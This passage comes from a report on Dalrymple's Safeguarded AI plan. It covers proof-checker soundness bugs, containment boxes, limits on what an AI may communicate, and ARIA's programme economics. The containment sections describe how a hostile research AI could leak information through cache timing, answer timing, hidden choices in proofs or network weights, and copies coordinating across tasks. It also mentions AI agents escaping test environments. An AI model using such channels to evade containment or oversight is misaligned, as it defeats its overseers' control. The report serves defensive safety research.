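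Each of these programs has only one correct output, so the researchers could compile each one with several compilers and compare the results. If five of the compiled versions print 17 and a sixth prints 12, at least one compiler is wrong, and nobody has to work out the answer by hand. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

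One of the compilers that Yang and colleagues tested with Csmith was CompCert, whose developers had proved that the code it produces behaves as the C program prescribes. Earlier versions had produced wrong code because of mistakes in the front end, which reads the C program and which the proof did not yet fully cover. But in the middle end, which rearranges a program to make it faster, they found bugs in every other compiler they tested and none in CompCert. By early 2011, the version under development was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, according to a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019).

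This is strong evidence that a proof works for the code it covers, but weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because Csmith generated its test programs at random.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers share a job by exchanging messages, and they have to stay consistent even if messages get lost. The developers of all three had machine-checked proofs that their programs correctly implemented the protocols, which are the rules the servers follow.

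The researchers reviewed the code, tested the running systems and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some gave clients wrong results, and some invalidated the verification guarantee. The researchers found none in the protocols, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017) quotes their explanation that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, where verified parts meet other components.

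The shim layer is unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system, the network and the disk. Suppose a server saves its state to disk, and the shim cuts records off at 4,096 bytes. If the saved record was longer than that, the server reads back an incomplete record after a restart. The server then follows the proved rules, but from a state it was never in.

A specification can leave out an important guarantee. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the study, gives the example of a guarantee that the system carries out each request at most once. Suppose a grid operator's computer sends a server a request to raise the batteries' output by 5 megawatts, the reply gets lost, and the computer sends the request again. A server that carries out both requests raises the output by 10 megawatts. The proof is still valid if the specification doesn't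 cover repeated requests.

Verification tools can fail without anyone noticing. If a verifier crashes and the script that runs it treats the absence of an error message as success, people will think the proof was completed when it wasn't.

The faults that kirancodes reported around the Lean version of zlib also lay outside what Claude had proved. Engineers can verify more of the surrounding software, including the operating system, as the developers of seL4 did, but every program still runs on hardware that nobody has proved correct. For a battery controller, the shim would be the code that reads the sensors and sends commands to the chargers, and ordinary testing would be most useful there.

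### False proofs that a checker accepted

Proof checkers have had bugs too. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least five soundness bugs, which are flaws that let the checker accept a false proof. AI systems helped find all of these bugs.

The first repair, described in release notes from Lean (2026), fixed a flaw that a user had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second followed Ramana Kumar's publication on 25 July of an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's official checker accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

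De Moura, whom skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the supposed disproof relied on two unrelated flaws, one in each checker. The flaw in Bailey's checker, nanoda, had been fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it.

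OpenAI found the other three flaws by having its internal models attack the checker. According to Lean's notes for the September release, all three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

The table shows how the other defences performed. Lean4Lean is a third checker, written in Lean itself.

| Repaired in 2026 | How it came to light | Would another defence have helped? |
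|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A user working with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, Lean's strict procedure blocked it |
| 28 July | The false disproof | The current nanoda did not share the flaw, but Lean4Lean did |
| 14 September | OpenAI's models | Yes, nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 14 September | OpenAI's models | No for nanoda, which accepted the false proof; Lean4Lean probably does not share the flaw |
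| 14 September | OpenAI's models | Yes, if the checker does not use Lean's runtime software |

### What each defence leaves uncovered

The oldest defence is to keep the checker small, but people also have to trust some software outside the checker. One of the September flaws was in the software that manages memory for Lean programs. In the same release, Lean's developers stopped supporting older versions of a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in the library could in rare cases make the checker accept false results.

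A second defence is to fix the list of axioms, the statements a proof may assume. Otherwise an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom. Comparator, the tool behind Lean's strict procedure, therefore rejects any proof that uses an axiom missing from the user's list, which normally contains Lean's three standard axioms.

The list doesn't help if the permitted axioms contradict each other. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) shows that the axioms can prove a false safety theorem only if they are contradictory. Suppose they prove that the cart's runtime check never accepts a bad plan, but it does accept one. Running the check on that plan is a finite calculation, and the axioms are strong enough to prove its result. They therefore prove both that the check accepts no bad plan and that it accepts this one. Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove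 its own consistency, so people have to take the axioms' consistency on trust. Mathematicians have used comparable axioms for generations without finding a contradiction, and a contradiction seems much less likely to cause trouble than a bug in a program.

Comparator takes the theorem from the user's trusted file, but the terms in that file are defined elsewhere. According to Lean's documentation, users should download a ready-built copy of the mathematical library only if they trust that nobody has changed its definitions. They also have to trust the operating system, the hardware and the sandbox in which Comparator builds the proof.

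Building a proof is risky because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it. It is safer to export the finished proof as plain data and give the checker only that data. This protects against flaws that an attacker can exploit only by running code alongside the checker, such as the one repaired on 22 July. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.0, other flaws survive the export and also affect Comparator, unless the user adds an external checker.

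A website run by Lean's developers collects such external checkers, and anyone can submit one. If two of them disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. That is true of most of the flaws in the table, but nanoda shared one with the official checker and Lean4Lean shared another. Lean4Lean's author had copied the design of the relevant part, including the mistake, from the official checker. Checkers written by AI models might have the same problem if the models all learned from the same code.

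The most ambitious defence is to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs about parts of its checker. The work exposed a soundness bug that Lean's developers then repaired, but the partial proofs had not protected Lean4Lean from inheriting it. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

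A verified checker still depends on the compiler that translated it and the processor it runs on. Its users, like CompCert's, need to know exactly which parts the proof covers.

### When the prover looks for flaws

Nearly all the recorded problems in verified software up to 2017 were accidents. Careful engineers left gaps, but nobody designed the proved code to exploit them, as a research AI might.

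Rare bugs are much more dangerous when an attacker is looking for them. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a trillion possible inputs. Random testing at 1,000 inputs a second would take about 32 years on average to find one. An attacker who notices the mistake in the checker's code can construct such an input at the first attempt. So six years of random testing without an error, as with CompCert, may be very reassuring about everyday use but give no assurance against an intelligent attacker.

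Independent checkers also protect less against attackers than against honest mistakes. If each of two checkers misses one honest mistake in 10,000 and their flaws are unrelated, both will miss the same mistake about once in 100 million. But an attacker can search for flaws deliberately. If finding a flaw in one checker takes a month, finding one in each might take two months, plus the time needed to build a single proof that gets past both. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two checkers by using a flaw in each, though the model may not have been looking for the second flaw.

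Using more checkers still makes the attack harder, especially if the attacker can't study all of them. Dalrymple's idea of sending each proof to several computing centres with different checkers would work better if the research AI had never seen the code of some of them. Keeping code secret conflicts with his wish for an open-source checker. One compromise would be to publish the main checker and keep a few others private.

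AI systems can also help defenders, as OpenAI's attack on Lean showed. A proof of a contradiction is easy to check, so people can use even an untrusted AI to look for flaws, then fix the ones it reports. If it reports none, they can't conclude much, because it may have missed a flaw or withheld one. Kang and Kim prove that any computable search that eventually stops will miss the violation in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI is at choosing what to try.

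When someone finds a flaw in a proof checker, people can run old proofs through the repaired version to learn which ones were invalid, but only if they kept the proofs. In Dalrymple's plan, the computing centres destroy their copies after checking them, so the originals would have to stay available inside the containment for as long as anyone uses the agents. An agent whose proof fails the new check may already have been running for months.

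Gaps in specifications and shims change in the same way. In the earlier example, the shim that cuts off long records does no harm until a record happens to exceed 4,096 bytes. A hostile research AI that knew about the limit could design a controller that writes a longer record on a chosen day and still satisfies its specification.

### Auditing proofs that nobody can read

People can look for some faults in a theorem without reading its proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of problem sets for AI provers, uses programs that search for three kinds:

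- **False claims.** One program tries small values, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. A claim that *f*(*n*) is always positive fails if *f*(5) is 0.
- **Impossible conditions.** A theorem about every number that is both below 0 and above 0 is true, but there are no such numbers. In the same way, a guarantee for a battery that is both empty and full would protect nothing.
- **Unproved assumptions.** The third program flags axioms that someone has added and gaps that someone has left in a proof.

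These programs can reject a bad theorem, but they can't recognise one that is true, satisfiable and too weak.

AI systems now produce proofs faster than people can audit them. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Kang and Kim point out that the catalogue of those proofs lists its review status as unchecked.

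A more famous proof received much closer attention. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read it all, and Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes Rubinstein's audit of the proof, which took less than two days. He scanned the 175,187 source files for hidden assumptions, compiled them all, confirmed that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran everything through Lean's checker again. He then used another checker, nanoda, on the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend. None of these checks found an error. Rubinstein ran them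 with Claude Code, so Claude had a part in both the proof and the audit, but he published his scripts so that others could repeat the work without it.

The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library also checked an exported copy with several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, and declared full confidence in the proof. This is probably the most thorough check an AI-written proof has ever had, and it used nearly all the defences that Lean's developers recommend.

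The auditors also had to confirm that the theorem was the right one. Rubinstein set out its five statements for people to read, with an explanation of each. The main statement used a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in the library. A Japanese report, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT tested whether the proof also yielded other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This test could have revealed whether the formal statement was weaker than the real one.

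Even in mathematics, people can dispute what a proof establishes after it has passed a formal check. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, the solution passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built themselves, but mathematicians still disagree about whether it answers the original question.

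The specification for a battery fleet would be harder to audit than either theorem, because no library contains an agreed definition of a safe fleet, and mathematicians haven't spent a century working out what follows from one. Engineers could still use Sutherland's test. Before showing the specification to the research AI, they could list properties that any safe fleet should have, such as enough reserve to supply the hospital for two hours on a winter evening, and try to prove each one from the specification and the world model. If a property doesn't follow, the specification may need another clause.

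## The containment box and the limits on what the research AI may communicate

Proof checkers and audits can keep people from releasing a dangerous agent, but they don't stop the research AI from copying itself onto the internet or hiding a message inside an agent that works perfectly. To prevent both, Dalrymple's plan needs a secure box and strict limits on what may leave it.

### Information going in and coming out

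In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Dalrymple describes the outermost layer of the box as verified hardware running a verified operating system. Engineers would have to prove that this layer provides confidentiality, meaning that no information leaks out, and integrity, meaning that none leaks in.

One proof would show that the processor's design meets its specification if semiconductors behave as physicists believe. A second would assume that specification and show that the operating system preserves both properties, whatever program runs on it. Because the result covers every program, nobody needs to understand or trust the research AI.

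*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Dalrymple, 2023) also recommends that developers verify the computing environment before they train a model large enough to cause a serious accident. They should control physical access to the machines so that nobody can help the AI escape, and the machines should erase themselves if intruders break in.

Leaks are much easier to prevent in one direction than in the other, according to *Side channels input versus output* (Dalrymple, 2022). A side channel is an unintended path for information. A working computer gives off heat, sound and radio waves, any of which an eavesdropper can use. Distance is the best defence, but even a distant observer can see when an output appears.

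A program inside the computer has far fewer options. If it computes a fixed mathematical function, its result depends only on its inputs and is the same wherever it runs, so the program can't learn where it is running. To make the program deterministic in this way, engineers would have to remove clocks, network access and random numbers, and make parallel processors combine their results in a fixed order. Programs on blockchains already run this way because many computers have to agree on the result.

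Commenters on the essay pointed out that real hardware can leak information about itself to the programs it runs. Rounding errors can reveal how a machine divides a sum among its processors. A program might also write to memory so often that neighbouring bits flip, and use the flips as a crude clock. Dalrymple concedes that no hardware is perfect but thinks the remaining leak is tiny. He cites rates of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and estimates that training GPT-3 took one to three million device-hours. That comes to at most 0.06 expected faults for the whole run. A run a thousand times as long could have 60, though random faults would still give the AI almost no information about the world.

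The essay concerns AI systems that train for one task, on material such as games or simulated physics, but the research AI would have far broader knowledge. Dalrymple expects its initial training to differ little from that of other large models, so its training data will probably cover viruses, human psychology and computer security. A deterministic box can only block information about what is happening outside now, except what people choose to provide, and can't remove knowledge the AI already has.

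### What seL4 and HACMS achieved

The best evidence that engineers can build such a box comes from seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification requires. They later proved integrity, meaning that a program can change only the data it has permission to change. In 2013, they added an information flow proof, which shows that if the kernel is set up correctly, a program can learn another program's data only through permitted channels.

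These proofs assume that the hardware works as documented and that attached devices can't bypass the kernel to reach memory. The information-flow proof also requires programs to take turns on a fixed schedule, and it doesn't cover information leaked through timing.

That last exclusion is serious for containment. Suppose the research AI shares a processor with a program that can communicate with the outside. Both use the cache, a small, fast memory for recent data. The AI can send a 1 by filling the cache with its own data, which slows the other program slightly on its next turn, or a 0 by leaving the cache alone. At one bit per turn and 100 turns a second, this could carry 8.6 million bits a day without breaking any rule that the proof covers. Running the two programs on separate machines would remove this channel, but the machines would still need some connection to let answers out.

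DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against attackers in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). In one trial, engineers rebuilt some of an unmanned helicopter's software and used seL4 to keep its parts separate. Professional hackers received control of one part and tried to reach the rest of the system, but failed.

In the 2023 list, Dalrymple cites HACMS as a demonstration that an unhackable isolation environment is possible, but concedes that AI hardware would need much more engineering. The trial supports a weaker conclusion, because the attackers were human and the helicopter's computers were much simpler than a data centre with thousands of graphics processors. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents escaped test environments meant to isolate them, but no published account shows that anyone had formally verified those environments.

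In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple called boxing "the easy part". He thought engineers could build containers that would hold a superintelligence for at least another 20 or 30 years. He conceded that current technology can't reach the highest security level on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, but expected companies to reach it within a few years because they want to protect their models from spies. That protection would also help contain the research AI, but spies start outside the data centre, while the AI is already running on the processors inside it, so defences against spies may have gaps that matter only against the AI.

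### One permitted answer

A box that releases nothing is useless, so Dalrymple wants to give the research AI problems that have exactly one correct answer. The AI has to supply the answer and a proof that it is the only correct one. A checker inside the box examines the proof. If the proof is valid, only the answer leaves the box.

The proof stays in the box because it could hide a long message. Choosing between just two names for something on each line of the 32,000-line zlib proof could encode 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes.

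Dalrymple requires a unique answer because this limits the AI's power over the world. If the question people ask already determines the answer, the AI can give that answer or withhold it, but it can't substitute one it prefers.

Most engineering problems have many good answers. Suppose people ask for a face mask with a certain cost, weight and filtering efficiency. Thousands of shapes might qualify, and the AI could engrave a message in the surface of one of them. Dalrymple told Cognitive Revolution that people would add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as preferring the smoothest shape and then the most uniform curvature, until only one design remained.

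For some problems, one tiebreaker is enough to leave a single permitted answer. Suppose two identical batteries together have to supply 10 megawatts, and every way of dividing the work costs the same. The AI could choose 10 and 0, 7 and 3, or any other split. A tiebreaker could require the sum of the squares of the two outputs to be as small as possible. Every split has the form 5 + *d* and 5 − *d*, so the squares add up to 50 + 2*d*², which is smallest when *d* is 0. This one-line proof shows that 5 and 5 is the only permitted answer.

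### How much an answer can carry

This report adds its own calculation to test whether Dalrymple's rule suits the agents he wants to build. If *N* answers are equally acceptable, the AI can use its choice among them to send up to log₂ *N* bits. The figures below assume that each number in a controller takes 16 bits.

| What leaves the box | Most the choice can carry |
|---|---|
| The only permitted answer | Nothing, apart from whether the AI answered |
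| One of 1,024 acceptable answers | 10 bits |
| A simple spacecraft controller with 8 coefficients | 128 bits |
| A network of 13,000 weights, the size of one ACAS Xu network | 208,000 bits (26 kilobytes) |
| A network of a million weights | 16 million bits (2 megabytes) |

Even when a question has only one valid answer, the AI can send one bit by choosing whether to answer. If answers are released as soon as they are ready, the AI can also send a message by choosing when to finish. A choice among 1,024 different seconds carries another 10 bits, so people should release answers only at fixed times.

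The last two rows are upper limits, because not every setting of the weights gives a network that passes the safety check. But the check removes little capacity. Even if only one network in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ passed, the 16 million bits would fall by only about 3,300, and the remainder could still hold as much text as three or four novels.

In principle, people could make the answer unique by listing all possible networks in a fixed order and asking for the first that meets the specification and reaches a certain level of performance. But to prove that a given network is the answer, the AI would have to show that every earlier network on the list fails at least one of these requirements, and there could be up to 2 to the power of 16 million of them. I know of no method that could do this for a useful controller.

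So the strict rule suits a battery schedule or the shape of a mask much better than a neural network, but most of the agents in Dalrymple's plan would contain neural networks. For these agents, the relevant rule seems to be the looser one he described to the Future of Life Institute, when he said it may be enough to verify "something kind of close to uniqueness".

### Getting close to a unique answer

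Commenting online as davidad, Dalrymple suggested several ways to reduce the AI's freedom of choice when strict uniqueness is out of reach.

The easiest way to limit hidden messages is to remove differences between networks that don't affect what they do. The order of the units in a hidden layer is one such difference. A layer of 128 units has 128! possible orders, so the choice of order can carry about 716 bits. A program could close this channel by sorting the units by a fixed rule before the network leaves the box.

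If sorting is too hard, people could keep the network sealed and let users ask it only for its next action. A message in the weights could then be read only if it affected the agent's behaviour. But suppose that every minute, each battery in the fleet of 200 has two equally acceptable power settings. By choosing between them, the controller could still send 200 bits a minute, or 288,000 a day, to anyone able to measure the batteries' output. In about 56 days it could transmit everything the research AI had stored in a million weights.

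Dalrymple therefore wants a proved limit on the number of acceptable behaviours that really differ. He suggested that a leak of perhaps 2 bits a day might be tolerable. At that rate, leaking 16 million bits would take about 22,000 years. But 2 bits a day allow a choice among only four behaviours each day, and the fleet's specification would normally permit far more.

Dalrymple's last suggestion is to choose randomly among equally good answers. If a fair public coin toss decides between two such answers, the AI communicates no information through the choice. If the AI can bias the toss so that its favourite wins 75 percent of the time, it communicates about 0.19 bits on average. Dalrymple hoped to train the AI to sample evenly from all the good answers and then to prove a limit on the remaining bias, but he said he had not worked out the details. He also worried that a malicious AI could hide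 harmful messages in irrelevant parts of a provably safe design, and he wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025.

The AI could instead release a short recipe for training a network. It might choose 20 training settings from 1,024 options each, and trusted software outside the box would train the network with public random numbers. The AI's choices could carry only 200 bits, however large the network is. The 2023 list similarly recommends limiting the complexity of the plans that leave the box. But 200 bits may also be too few to convey what the AI has discovered about controlling batteries. The resulting network would still need a safety proof, and a developer who can adjust only 20 settings may struggle to produce a network that has one.

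These limits apply to one answer, but Dalrymple wants agents for many purposes. If each agent can carry 10 bits, 1,000 agents can carry 10,000 bits, which is about half a page of text. Erasing the AI's memory between tasks might not stop it from spreading a message across the agents. If the tasks are numbered, identical copies of the AI could each work out the same message and contribute the part that matches their task. People would need a limit on the total leak, just as they need one on the total risk from a thousand battery fleets.

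Even when the unique-answer rule works, it excludes many useful tasks. Dalrymple estimated in 2026 that tasks with a specification and a unique solution account for 5 to 12 percent of GDP, and he called the rule "quite restrictive".

### Earlier designs for a box

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed much of this. It suggests running a dangerous AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. As a toy example, suppose you hide 3 and 4 by adding a secret 1,000 to each. Someone else can add 1,003 and 1,004 to get 2,007 without knowing your numbers. You then subtract 2,000 to get 7. Real schemes are far more secure and allow any calculation, not just addition.

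Under this encryption, an observer without the key can't distinguish the AI's calculations from those of a harmless program, so heat or radio waves from the processor reveal nothing useful. The AI must design a new AI that is "certifiably friendly". The operators then destroy the original and run an encrypted test on its design. They decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the design passed. They run the new AI and decrypt its output only if it did.

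Christiano also saw that the box could deliver answers to other problems if those answers were unique and checkable. If several answers were acceptable, the AI could influence people through its choice. A commenter objected that people who could verify that an AI from a hostile source was friendly could almost certainly build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano replied that the AI would find the proof, so people would only need a formal language for stating what friendliness is. He admitted that this might be just as hard. Safeguarded AI requires something much easier to define, such as a battery controller that never exceeds 45 °C.

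Encryption at this scale is extremely slow. *FHE can't save us* (2024) estimates that it makes calculations require 1,000 to 1,000,000 times more computation. Without extra hardware, a one-day calculation would take nearly three years at the lower figure and about 2,700 years at the higher one. Dalrymple lists this kind of box as an optional extra for a civilisation willing to wait until it becomes practical.

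Other researchers tried to limit what an AI can communicate instead of what it can compute. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed Oracle AI, which can act on the world only by answering questions. Its main weakness is that a sufficiently clever AI might use its answers to persuade people to let it out.

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke responded in 2017 with a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list people wrote in advance. A choice from eight options carries only 3 bits, too few for a persuasive argument. This design needs no formal specification, so people could use it for questions that Safeguarded AI can't handle. But the oracle's choice could still do harm if one of the eight options is disastrous and people can't tell which. In Dalrymple's plan, the proof is supposed to rule out the disastrous option.

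In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed changing the AI's incentives instead. Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and seeks reward only until the door opens. Any effect it has on the outside world would come too late to change that reward, so it should have no incentive to manipulate the operator into helping it seize power. The researchers proved that the agent eventually has no such incentive, under assumptions about how it learns what its reward depends on. Dalrymple's box doesn't require assumptions about the AI's goals, which is an advantage if the research AI comes from ordinary machine learning and its goals are unknown.

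### Does undecidability rule out containment?

Some computer scientists argue that no box can work. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues base their argument on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program.

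For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and cut off a hospital's electricity if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so predicting whether the program will harm anyone would require solving a famous mathematical problem, Goldbach's conjecture.

Any other program can replace the search, with the harmful instruction set to run once that program stops. A procedure that could always predict harm could therefore always predict whether a program stops, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as preventing a program from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, and they conclude that containment in this sense is also impossible.

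The proof is sound, but Dalrymple's box doesn't have to predict what the research AI will do, because it blocks every route to the outside except the one for checked answers. In the hospital example, if the program has no connection to the electricity supply, engineers don't need to know whether the search will succeed. The proof itself assumes that isolation works. Alfonseca and colleagues treat the search as harmless because a Turing machine, the idealised computer in their argument, is cut off from the world. Harm occurs only when a separate instruction acts outside the machine.

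A general impossibility result also allows proofs about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. At the time, there were about 40 five-state programs that nobody could prove would run forever. An online collaboration settled all the five-state cases in 2024 with a machine-checked proof.

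Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But people can build AI systems that are aligned by construction, using a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They conclude that safety should come from a system's architecture rather than from inspecting it afterwards. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept recommendations even from an AI that nobody understands, provided it supplies a safety proof for each recommended action.

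Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling, and that problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change are too broad for it. This is a fair objection to a plan that promises verified solutions to such problems as a whole, but it applies less to a battery controller, which is closer to train scheduling. For the research AI, the proof has to cover only the hardware and operating system around it.

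The proof checker only has to decide whether the proof it is given is valid, not whether the agent is safe, so it doesn't have to solve an undecidable problem. An agent stays in the box if the research AI can't find a proof or the checker runs out of time, which means some safe agents will stay there.

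## ARIA's programme from 2024 to 2026 and its economic argument

Even a perfect box is of little use if nobody pays for it or if companies would rather release their most capable AI than keep it inside. In April 2024, ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, about 7 percent of the £800 million that TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) gives as the agency's budget for its first five years. Dalrymple's thesis also included a game-theoretic argument that rivals could come to prefer verified agents to unrestricted AI. Within two years, ARIA had cancelled one of the programme's three parts and redirected another.

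### Three doubts and £59 million

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common doubt. One would build a language and tools to let ordinary engineers formally specify safety in the real world, which many people think nobody can do. The machine-learning area addressed those who accept that this is possible but expect provably safe agents to be uncompetitive. It would train such an agent in simulation to outperform uncertified controllers and cope better with accidents. The applications area would get an organisation to run one in production, to answer the doubt that anyone would use it.

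ARIA wanted the programme to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where a verified agent would improve on existing operations and be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed.

ARIA first chose 22 theory projects and asked them to jointly produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. One project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, concerns supermartingale certificates, the family that includes reach-avoid certificates. The awards were modest; the University of Oxford reported £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000 for three of the projects.

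ARIA planned to follow this with larger sums for software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI* announced £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the platform and its user interface, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. The largest award, £18 million, was to go to one non-profit organisation for the secret machine-learning work.

### What the application teams produced

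By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had asked for proposals in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. In telecommunications, for example, an agent might decide how a mobile transmitter divides its beams among users, to reduce the transmitter's energy use.

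According to the thesis, the teams' preparatory work at this stage was to find out what each industry needed and to draft models and specifications by hand, before the programme's own tools existed.

ARIA describes in some detail the results of one team, SAILS, led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. The team studied the supply chains that deliver medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library of mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for verified agents. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test some of them. The results are useful, but they concern demand and modelling, and ARIA does not mention any agent with a proof.

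In 2026, ARIA dropped the funding call for the programme's next phase, which was supposed to lead to a verified controller on a real grid or supply chain. It let the existing projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few.

### Why two rivals might both choose safe design

Dalrymple hoped the demonstration would also persuade rival countries and companies that they could use their most powerful AI only inside systems with safety guarantees without losing too much. He models that choice as a game between two players, who each choose either this "safe design" or "mainstream" AI without such limits. A player who wins the race with mainstream AI scores 1 if there is no accident. If either player causes an accident, both score 0.

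His main assumptions are:

- Safe design takes ten years to make the world resilient enough for unrestricted AI. During those years it earns 16.9 percent of what unrestricted AI would earn, and afterwards it earns everything.
- Money loses 5.33 percent of its value for each year of waiting, which was the main US interest rate at the time.
- The risk of an accident is 50 percent with mainstream AI and 0.6 percent with safe design.
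- A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins the race 5 percent of the time. If both choose the same, each wins half the time.
- The loser keeps a tenth of the value if the winner used mainstream AI, but 99 percent if the winner used safe design, because safe design is supposed to be a shared, international effort.

At that discount rate, the first ten years account for about 40.5 percent of all future value and later years for 59.5 percent. Safe design therefore keeps about 66 percent of the value of mainstream AI (0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405).

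The payoffs follow from this:

1. If both choose safe design, the winner gets 0.663 and the loser 0.657. The average is 0.660, and the 0.6 percent risk lowers it to 0.656.
2. If both choose mainstream, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0.1. The average is 0.55, and an even chance of an accident halves it to 0.275.
3. If only one chooses mainstream, that player wins 95 percent of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which gives 0.475. The other 5 percent, in which the safe rival wins, add 0.033. The total is 0.508.
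4. The safe player in the same race gets 0.033 from the few wins and 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.048, from the losses without an accident. The total is 0.081.

| Your choice | If the other chooses safe design | If the other chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose safe design, a player who switches to mainstream sees their payoff fall from 0.66 to 0.51. If both choose mainstream, a player who switches to safe design sees their payoff fall from 0.28 to 0.08. Both matching choices are therefore equilibria, since neither player can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

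In a stag hunt, your best choice depends on what you expect the other player to do. On these figures, safe design is the better choice only if you think the other player is at least 57 percent likely to choose it too. This is one reason Dalrymple wanted rivals to be able to check each other's certificates.

The choice between racing and safe design also depends on what the players believe about the technology. Dalrymple's later version of the thesis says safe design is currently perceived as needing 30 years of research to deliver 3 percent of the value of unrestricted AI. On those figures, two players who both chose safe design would get 0.23 each, less than the 0.28 they would get by racing. Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would change the perception to 13 years and 6 percent, enough to make joint safe design an equilibrium.

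### How dangerous mainstream AI has to be

Dalrymple chose the 50 percent accident risk as the least confident position between two outcomes, not as an estimate from evidence, and many people would put the risk much lower. He plotted how the payoffs change with this risk at a discount rate of 1 percent, but the table uses a different rate. The same formulas also give the payoffs at that rate.

Let *r* be the accident risk of mainstream AI. A player who abandons joint safe design gets 0.95 × (1 − *r*) + 0.033, which exceeds the 0.656 from staying unless *r* is at least 0.34. So if both players put the risk above about a third, neither has a reason to defect. But at a risk of 10 percent, a defector would get 0.89.

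Below that threshold, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would still be better off with joint safe design than with a race, but each would gain more by defecting, so they would need an agreement with inspections and penalties. At a risk of 10 percent, the penalty would have to reduce a defector's payoff by at least 0.23, about a third of the value of cooperation.

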